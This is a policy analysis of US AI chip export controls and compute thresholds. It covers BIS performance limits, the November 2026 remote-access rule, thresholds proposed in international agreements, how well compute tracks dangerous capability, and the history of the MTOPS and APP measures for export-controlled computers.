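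Large data-centre companies could have applied for a separate status, universal validated end user. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice about new export filing codes, a single authorisation would have let such a company build data centres around the world, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have limited companies from the United States and its close allies to placing 25% of their total AI computing power outside those countries. A company that owned a million H100s could have placed 250,000 there, five times a country's allowance. Because the limit was a percentage, companies could also have expanded abroad as they expanded at home, without BIS revising it.

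The rule also used totals to decide how closely to check a sale. For certain transactions, buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not transfer the chips elsewhere, including by renting out access to them. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that BIS had to receive this certification before the first shipment if the order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS never enforced any of these provisions.

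The January 2026 policy on sales to China also sets a percentage limit, but applies it to each product separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security caps a chip's total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. If American customers had received two million H200s, China could receive one million. Because each product has its own cap, China's total could grow with each new chip that qualifies. The policy also allows China fewer of any chip that sells poorly in the United States, which limits Nvidia's ability to use China as a market for old designs.

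### The limit of November 2026

None of these limits on shipments to China applied to a Chinese company that rented chips in another country. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if shipping those chips to the company would have required a licence.

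The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. It aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so exceeding the threshold triggers a review rather than a ban.

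In H100s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

Together, 758 H100s have a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If they achieve 40% of that for 90 days, they perform:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 758 of DeepSeek's H800s would have finished in about five months at the speed the company reported. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need roughly five months for the first and six for the second. The largest models would take far too long to train on that many chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5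 × 10²⁶ operations, and 758 H100s would need more than 50 years to do that many.

The rule limits how much computing power a Chinese company can use at once but not for how long. A company willing to wait could therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to train a model like the best open ones of early 2025. In a year, 758 H100s could perform 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the total used to train DeepSeek-V3.

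The performance allowed under the limit also depends on the chips. A customer could rent 200 of the fastest B300s, 758 H100s or about 2,400 A100s. The B300s would be the slowest group at 8-bit precision, with about two-thirds of the H100s' total speed, because their high 4-bit speed uses up the TPP allowance. The A100s would have the most total memory bandwidth, about three times as much as the B300s, so the limit favours old chips for generating answers, although they need more power and space. H20s don't count towards the limit because they fall outside 3A090. A limit on the total depends on a good definition of which chips count, so BIS still needs its limits on individual chips.

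The limit on how much computing power a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence looks strict compared with the January policy. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly each have licences to buy up to 100,000 H200s, which is 132 times as much computing power as that limit allows. BIS may simply want to examine both kinds of deal, but a Chinese company could get far more computing power through one approved purchase than through many small rentals.

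### Limits in proposed international agreements

Some researchers want governments to agree on much lower totals. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². To make these rules enforceable, it would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

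At 40% of peak, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. An owner could therefore secretly complete a training run that should have been monitored, but inspectors would have years to find a forbidden one. Memory would also limit the owner. At the 13 bytes per parameter that DeepSeek used, 16 H100s could hold a model of at most 98 billion parameters during training, even with no memory set aside for intermediate results.

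These figures depend on how the agreement defines an H100-equivalent. Sixteen H100s equal 106 H20s by TPP but only 13 by memory capacity. The 106 H20s have about eight times the memory and memory bandwidth of the 16 H100s. An agreement could calculate H100-equivalents both ways and use the higher number. That would stop an owner from choosing chips that are strong in the quantity the agreement doesn't count.

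*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of those four set them in operations per second. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence from 10¹⁷ and ban anything above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. The table converts these limits, and the US ones, into H100s at 16-bit precision.

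| Rule or proposal | Limit | H100s | Operations in 90 days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, unmonitored chips | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 4.9 × 10²² |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10¹⁷ per second | 101 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| BIS, November 2026, licence | 12 million TPP | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 10¹⁸ per second | 1,011 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10¹⁹ per second | 10,111 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
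| AI Diffusion Rule, country allowance | 790 million TPP | 49,924 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Executive Order 14110, report | 10²⁰ per second | 101,112 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 10²⁰ per second | 101,112 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The two proposals differ largely in how much time they give inspectors to notice a forbidden training run. Both would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations. At peak speed, a cluster at the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years to perform that many, while one at the limit in *Keep the Future Human* would need 116 days. A lower speed limit gives inspectors longer but requires regulating many more data centres. Neither proposal has to prevent every cluster that could eventually exceed the training limit, provided that somebody finds each one before it does.

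### Splitting a large order

A buyer can try to stay under any of these totals by splitting its chips into smaller groups. The November rule counts chips across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked sites that pool their computing, share work and copy data between them, so that they run as one facility. This definition is better than the 2023 order's because an operator can't escape it by moving half the chips to another building or using a slower network. But whether two data centres are linked now depends on how the operator runs them, which is harder to check than distance or bandwidth.

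Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies. Each provider stays below the limit, and none has connected its data centre to the others. The customer could still train one model across all ten sites with a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. Training across ten separate groups of chips takes nearly 1.6 times as much computation as training at one site to get the same result, according to Epoch AI's figures. Allowing for that, 90 days on the 7,000 chips would equal about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations at a single site, four times V3's total.

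It is unclear whether the customer's software would make these ten facilities linked data centres. Even if it did, each cloud company would know only about its own contract, and the licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows. To deal with this, BIS could require cloud companies to report smaller rentals too, and then add up the rentals for each customer and its parent company.

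BIS should also make clear whether the 12,000,000 limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Wiley Rein's summary refers to computing power provided to "an entity", Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies", and BIS itself uses both singular and plural in introducing the rule. If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre could serve 100 Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without a licence. If it applies to all of them together, a data centre would need a licence once 95 start-ups had each rented an eight-chip server. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping these customers' computing power separate from the rest, which would at least make the total easier to calculate.

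### Checking the total after the sale

A laboratory can test a chip once, before export, but a limit on a data centre's total computing power needs continuing checks because the centre's customers can change every month. BIS wrote its rule to cover such changes, so an operator that buys chips for European customers and later rents them to Chinese ones needs a licence once it passes the limit, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

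That threat should work on large cloud companies, which need a steady supply of new American chips. It is weaker against a company that has all the chips it wants and is willing to hide its customers. BIS requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, but a front company can conceal its ownership. BIS also says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip controls, to give their governments a reason to look for evasion themselves.

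Satellites would be little help at this scale. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because such sites need large and unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The estimate comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but 758 H100s would draw less than one megawatt. Satellite images also can't show who is renting the chips.

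Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary commercial customers also each use about as much power as a data centre at the lower level.

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore have more confidence in tracking each new chip from the factory to a monitored facility, which can work whatever the limit is. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and their memory, so governments would know where to start counting. Chips already in use are harder to track. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. A secret project would need only a small fraction of those to exceed any limit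 in the table.

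## How closely does any hardware measure follow dangerous capability?

Limits on chips and data centres are based on computing power, but governments worry about what people will do with it. A hardware rule therefore depends on three links: a chip's specification affects how much computation the buyer can do in total, that total affects how capable a model the buyer can train or run, and a capable model may help someone do harm. The evidence is weaker for the later links.

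Regulators start with hardware because it is the easiest part of AI development to control. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains, large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys chips, and officials can count operations. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, which spread much more easily.

### The dangers that BIS names

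In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its rules by saying that large AI models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and help armed forces plan faster and more accurately. It also mentioned target recognition, unmanned combat systems, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. A press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) adds radar, jamming, signals intelligence and abusive facial-recognition surveillance. In November 2026 BIS repeated the concern about weapons, added cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation, and made clear that it worries about running advanced models as well as training them.

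BIS did not derive any of its limits from a measured danger. In 2023 it sorted chips by their usefulness for training, and the middle band held chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large systems. BIS seems to have based the numbers on products such as the A100. It has not said how much computation a model needs before it can help someone design a weapon, and no single figure would fit all the dangers on its list. A drone, for example, has to recognise targets with a small onboard chip, which can fall far below every limit in 3A090.

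### From chips to able models

The total computation used in training is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that peak they achieve, times the running time. A chip limit restricts only the peak speed. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) report in *Whack-a-Chip* that the Chinese company Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a strong open model released in November 2024, on H20s, which needed no licence at the time. Running at 40% of their peak for 90 days, about 7,200 H20s could match the computation behind DeepSeek-V3. That is less than 1% of the estimated 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered.

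The link between computation and ability is looser, but researchers have measured it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They relate ability to training computation like this:

ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 to a model's score. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. A developer with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the computation would therefore be about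 eight months behind.

This formula gives a rough estimate of how much chip exports to China would shorten the American lead. IFP forecast that the American advantage in new computing power for 2026 would be 31-fold without chip sales to China and 3.3-fold with large sales. If the two countries' largest training runs differed by the same ratios, the American lead would be about a year without the sales and about four months with them. The value of k differs between the Llama families, which widens the estimates to 9 to 15 months without sales and 3 to 5 months with them.

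According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is roughly the lag the formula predicts, although Chinese developers also use different methods and learn from American models.

Individual models can differ greatly from what the formula predicts. GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and OpenAI would have needed 28 times as much training computation to get that gain from computation alone. Yet GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training. A regulator who ranked the two by training computation would have put them in the wrong order. The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of measure, presuming that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than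 10²⁵ operations.

### Less computation for the same ability

As algorithms and data improve, b rises and developers need less computation to reach a given score. Ho and colleagues estimate that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, though results across their three model families range from no change to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Anson Ho worked on both estimates, so they are not independent.

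MIRI, a research institute in California, published a higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, it identified the models that had reached that level with the least computation so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The estimate of 60× per year depends on weights that the author assigned to the levels by judgement.

The differences matter a lot for small groups of chips, such as the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let people keep unmonitored. In 90 days, those chips could do about 1/67 of the computation DeepSeek used for V3. The table shows how long after V3's release in December 2024 better methods would take to close that gap.

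| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 16 H100s could match V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 6.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 1.1 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.0 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that this point came in about October 2026. All these estimates are uncertain, because few companies publish how much computation they use and developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Still, a simple comparison also suggests fast progress. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard knowledge test, which implies that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell two- to fivefold a year.

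Small clusters may benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computation in larger training runs: the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. A modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the older design in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, though, and the researchers extended the trend to 10²³.

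### Borrowed ability

DeepSeek lets anyone download DeepSeek-V3, so nobody needs to train it again. Developers can also copy a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability and took 3% of the computation to train.

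Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, seriously limits what hardware rules can do. The stronger model runs on its owner's chips, so a company in China can collect answers from an American model without importing anything. It then needs only enough hardware to train its own model on them. That model will not usually overtake the original, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

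People who download a model avoid even the cost of training one. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

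The largest downloadable models still need a fair amount of hardware. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third on an independent index of ability. Stored in 4 bits each, the parameters would fill 18 H100s or 15 H20s. The 16 unmonitored H100s could not hold the model, but 15 H20s could, with about a seventh of the H100s' combined TPP. For this use, memory capacity is a much better measure than TPP.

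### Three uses with different hardware needs

No comparable formula links ability to harm. Even a good general score hides differences that matter. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, which is probably closer to what a hacker needs. Harm also depends on resources outside the model, such as a laboratory or a way into the victim's network.

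The hardware a harmful project needs depends on whether it has to train a leading model, run many copies of one, or use an existing model for a single task.

Training a leading model takes by far the most computing power. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, nearly 2,000 times the limit in BIS's November 2026 rule. A limit on total computing power can separate a project of that size from almost everything else.

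Running many copies of a model matters for work that can be divided up, such as probing thousands of networks or reading a whole population's messages. The number of copies depends on the number of chips, and on their memory as much as their arithmetic speed. The chips don't have to be in one place. Somala reports that many of China's "10,000-GPU clusters" are unconnected chips in different places. Such clusters are poorly suited to training a leading model but can run existing ones well.

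Better software also lets the same chips run more copies. Somala says DeepSeek's R1 costs about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, and argues that such an advantage could outweigh a 15-fold shortage of hardware. But the figure matches the ratio of the two companies' prices, which include profit. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reduces this problem by tracking downloadable models, whose prices are held down by competition because any company can offer them. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it finds that efficiency improves about threefold a year, a result quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. American companies can use most of the same improvements.

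Some large-scale uses need so little hardware that no hardware limit could prevent them. At its maximum of about 2,100 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, one H20 could write 1.8 million 100-token social-media posts a day. The supply of convincing accounts and willing readers will constrain a disinformation campaign long before the supply of chips does.

### What one difficult task costs

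A single task can take little computing power even when it is very hard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, which halves HAWK's effective key size. For a small version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less.

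The researcher directing the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work. The whole project used about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's customer prices. It harmed nobody, since no product used HAWK and the larger keys are still impractical to break, but the same method could find a weakness in something people rely on.

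Anthropic did not say how many chips the model used, but the cost gives a rough upper bound. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour when it calculated the cost of V3. At that price, $100,000 pays for 50,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of what V3's training took. Using them all in 60 hours would take about 830 chips, close to the 758 H100s that BIS's latest limit allows. An attacker with a tenth as many chips could do the same work in 25 days, if the work can be slowed down that much. The cost will probably fall too, since Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* finds that reaching a given ability by running a model gets cheaper quickly.

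The attacker would still need a model as good as Mythos Preview, and training one takes far more hardware than using it. So for a single task, the important question is who can use the model. Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a similar view in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which studies a proposed security processor that would enforce rules on AI chips. They argue that developing a forbidden model would require tampering with many chips, while a few would be enough to misuse an existing model and one might be enough to steal it.

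### Do performance limits chase the wrong thing?

Gupta and colleagues call the existing hardware limits "blind to the intended downstream use of models" and argue that better software can overcome them. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model for which Tencent combined a mixture-of-experts design with 16-bit arithmetic and software that divides the model's data among many chips.

The example shows that a permitted chip can train a strong model, but it doesn't show that software cancels out a hardware disadvantage, because all these methods also work on an H100. Gupta and colleagues also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. Tencent probably needed many more chips than an American company would have.

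*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a better argument for the same conclusion. If the computation needed for a catastrophically dangerous model keeps falling, small unmonitored clusters will eventually be able to train one. Rules on computing power would stop working altogether if a single consumer GPU were enough.

Supporters of hardware limits can reply that better methods help the leader too. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, two developers with the same methods have the same b, so their abilities differ by k times the logarithm of the ratio of their computation, and progress in software doesn't change that difference. A developer with ten times the computation stays 0.39 ahead, or further ahead if large training runs gain more from new methods. The record so far supports this. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, and in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as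 much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

If the best models improve twice as fast while their lead in ability stays the same, a follower reaches the leader's present level in half as many months. Whether that leaves enough time depends on the defence. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publishing it, and a standards body can drop a weak candidate before anyone uses it. Software is harder to protect, because people already struggle to check and repair all the flaws that AI models find. Developing a new vaccine usually takes longer than the four to ten months by which downloadable models trail closed ones. The argument for staying ahead is therefore strong for encryption standards and weak for biological weapons.

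### Which measure suits which danger

The table lists the hardware needed for each of the main dangers that BIS names. Aggregate TPP works best for leading models because their training depends mostly on arithmetic and takes far more chips than ordinary work.

| Danger | Hardware needed | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| A new leading model that could help design weapons or plan wars | Tens of thousands of chips or more | Aggregate TPP |
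| Cyber-espionage or surveillance on a large scale | Many chips, not necessarily connected | Total memory bandwidth and capacity, alongside aggregate TPP |
| One cyber attack or weapon design using an existing model | At most hundreds of chips, or a paid account | None |
| Disinformation | One chip or a few | None |
| Target recognition and missile guidance | A small chip in the weapon | None of the measures for data-centre chips |

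Where no hardware measure follows a dangerous capability, the company running the model can refuse requests, check who its customers are and guard the model against theft. These precautions help only until someone releases a comparable model for download. After that, a hardware limit would matter only if it were low enough to stop people from running that model, which for Kimi K3 means fewer than 15 H20s.

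## Why do fixed limits go out of date, and what could replace them?

As software improves, a dangerous project needs less computing, which is a reason to lower a fixed limit. But ordinary products also get faster until they reach the limit, which is a reason to raise it. The US government faced this problem with its export rules for computers in the 1990s, and it kept raising the limit.

### Millions of theoretical operations per second

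Those rules covered whole computers, because fast ones help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a peak speed counted in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Chipmakers calculated a rating for every processor, and computer companies did so for every machine. Like TPP, CTP did not account for software or the time a processor spends waiting for memory.

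In 1996 the United States required a licence to export a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a country such as China, Russia or India. The limit rose to 20,000 by mid-2000, 28,000 that August, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions since 1993 that together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

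GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that officials based the 28,000 MTOPS limit on what manufacturers expected to sell within the next six months. The fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and a 6,100 MTOPS processor was due that autumn. Industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so the President set the limit slightly higher. BIS appears to have chosen its 2026 limit of 21,000 TPP in a similar way, to fit a particular chip.

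A 1998 law also required the President to report on every military use of the computers that a higher limit would free from control. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military programs that ran on computers rated up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines rated above 20,000. GAO found that the President's report listed only 22 programs. In 2001, when the limit was already far above 10,000 MTOPS, the government's nuclear weapons agency concluded that computers with an effective performance at or above that level would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

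The increase to 190,000 had the weakest justification. It began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies in August 2001. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would capture sales in China if the limit stayed where it was. Commerce did no formal study of foreign supply. GAO contacted the ten companies that the President's report had named as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing them. Others had no plans to do so in 2002, or no plans at all, because they saw little software or demand for such powerful machines. The old limit had also been a small burden on the industry. In 2001 exporters applied for just 16 licences for computers rated at 85,000 or above, and Commerce approved 15.

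### Clusters of ordinary computers

GAO's more basic objection in 2000 was that the limit applied to single machines, but buyers could link many small ones. A technical committee had reported that clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. India, one of the countries the limit targeted, already had such clusters. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that linking computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, which is close to IFP's later estimate of the extra cost for a cluster of B30As.

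Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand, and some programs could not be divided. The State Department still argued that clusters had made the controls unworkable. GAO disagreed in 2002, pointing out that a higher limit would spare countries the trouble of building clusters. GAO has the better argument, since a control that makes computing slower and more laborious still has some effect. But that effect was much smaller than a limit of 28,000 suggested.

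By then the measure was failing as well as the limit. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how fast data moved inside the machine. Officials, academics and company representatives at a 1997 meeting found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. In 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS needed replacing.

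### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), took effect in April 2006. GAO traces it to the 2000 audit, which led Commerce's technical advisers to convene a panel of experts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), MTOPS had greatly overrated machines built from ordinary processors, and even experts had trouble agreeing on the correct value for some computers. The new formula is:

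APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak speed of each processor in trillions of 64-bit operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers (the format used in scientific calculation). W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. Vector processors get the higher weight because vector computers achieved a larger share of their peak speed on the programs that concerned the government, whereas TPP does not adjust for achieved speed.

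The guide's examples include the Cray XT3, a supercomputer built from ordinary AMD processors. Each one ran at 2.6 billion clock ticks per second and performed two operations per tick. For a machine with 4,096 of them:

R = 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0052

APP = 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096 = 6.39 weighted teraflops

A processor in Cray's X1E vector machine had about 3.5 times the peak speed of one of these AMD processors but more than ten times the APP.

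APP did not solve the problem of clusters. Exporters added up all the processors in a machine like the Cray XT3 because it had a specially designed network. If the servers were connected by standard Ethernet or InfiniBand, exporters counted only the fastest server. The same number of AMD processors in four-processor servers linked by Ethernet would have an APP of 0.00624, about a thousandth of the Cray's. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, linked by InfiniBand, would have counted as a single eight-chip server.

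APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which also makes it useless for AI chips. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, but its APP would be about 1/67 as high because Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed. APP remains in use for general-purpose processors, and AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server chips.

### How quickly chips outgrow a limit

AI chips are improving fast enough to repeat this history. Across the 102 Nvidia data-centre chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, 16-bit speed grew by 62.3% a year and memory bandwidth by 22.6%. For the best chip of each year, the rates were 68.7% and 29.6%. A product line that starts at a quarter of a TPP limit and improves by 62.3% a year reaches the limit in less than three years.

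A fixed limit also becomes stricter relative to the best American chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that, under the limits in force in 2025, the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could export. Allowing exports of the H200 reduced this ratio to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rule, and reduced the ratio for TPP per dollar from 5.16 to 2.57. But if the best chips keep improving by 68.7% a year and the H200 remains the best exportable chip, the TPP ratio will return to 23.6 in about three and a half years.

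The TPP limit in the January 2026 policy will also fall behind the best chips faster than the memory limit will. The TPP limit is 35% of the fastest B300's TPP, while the memory limit is about 81% of that chip's memory bandwidth. After three more years at the measured rates, they would be about 7% and 37% of the best chip's figures. The TPP limit would then exclude many chips that are well within the memory limit. The best chips still allowed would have a lot of memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed, as the H20 did.

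A government that wants to hold back a rival may welcome a widening gap. But a fixed limit is politically difficult to keep, because more products cross it every year and their makers ask for relief.

### Three ways to set the number

BIS could keep a fixed number, tie the limit to the leading American chip, or set it slightly above what China can make. The table shows the TPP that each method would allow, using 50% of the leading chip's TPP and a 10% margin over China's as examples. The American chip is the fastest version of the B300, and the Chinese chip is Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has a TPP of about 12,000.

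| Limit | TPP allowed with the best chips of 2025 | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Half of the best American chip | 30,000 | About 144,000 |
| 10% above the best Chinese chip | About 13,000 | Depends on Huawei |

A fixed limit is the easiest kind for a chip designer to plan around, at least until BIS changes it, and officials can apply it without knowing what China can make. But every revision encourages lobbying. In 2002 the government more than doubled the MTOPS limit because of an industry forecast that proved wrong.

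A limit set as a fraction of the leading chip's performance rises automatically as chips improve, so companies have less need to ask for increases. In effect, it keeps buyers a certain length of time behind the leading chip. At the rate the best chips have been improving, half of today's top TPP is what the top chip had about 16 months ago, while half of today's top memory bandwidth is what the top chip had 2.7 years ago. President Trump's suggestion of selling China a Blackwell chip cut down by 30% to 50% followed this logic.

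Proposals for limits that move with the technology are older than AI chips. GAO described a proposal from Sandia National Laboratories to set the computer limit at a multiple of one mass-produced American processor and review it every six months. A company might first have had to sell 100 or 500 of its computers at home. Others suggested requiring a licence for any computer fast enough to rank among the world's top 500. One official objected that a limit based on sales would have nothing to do with national security, and the same is true of a limit set at a fraction of Nvidia's best chip.

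Regulators can set a limit as a fraction of the top chip's performance without intelligence about China, but this gives the leading chipmaker some control over the limit. The B300's fast 4-bit mode alone raises a 50% limit from 20,000 to 30,000. A domestic sales requirement like Sandia's would at least stop a company from raising the limit by announcing a chip that hardly anyone buys. The January 2026 policy has a similar condition, though BIS uses it to decide which chips may go to China.

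### A margin over what China can make

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed the third method, a "rolling technical threshold", in an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). It would let American companies sell China chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip China can produce itself "at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would define the threshold for each generation of chips by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly intelligence assessment of Chinese production.

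Moolenaar rejects a limit set at a fraction of the American chip's performance because it would let Chinese AI advance at the American pace. A limit slightly above the performance of Chinese chips would keep buyers dependent on American hardware while giving them little extra performance. To prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", the proposal would also cap China's total computing power at 10% of the American total, counting both domestic and imported chips. The same technical threshold would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies.

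According to IFP's forecast, China would have gained about 3% as much new computing power as the United States in 2026 without American chips. If the cap applied to those additions, China could import enough chips to add about another 7%, for a total of about 10%. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a tenfold gap means a lag of about eight months.

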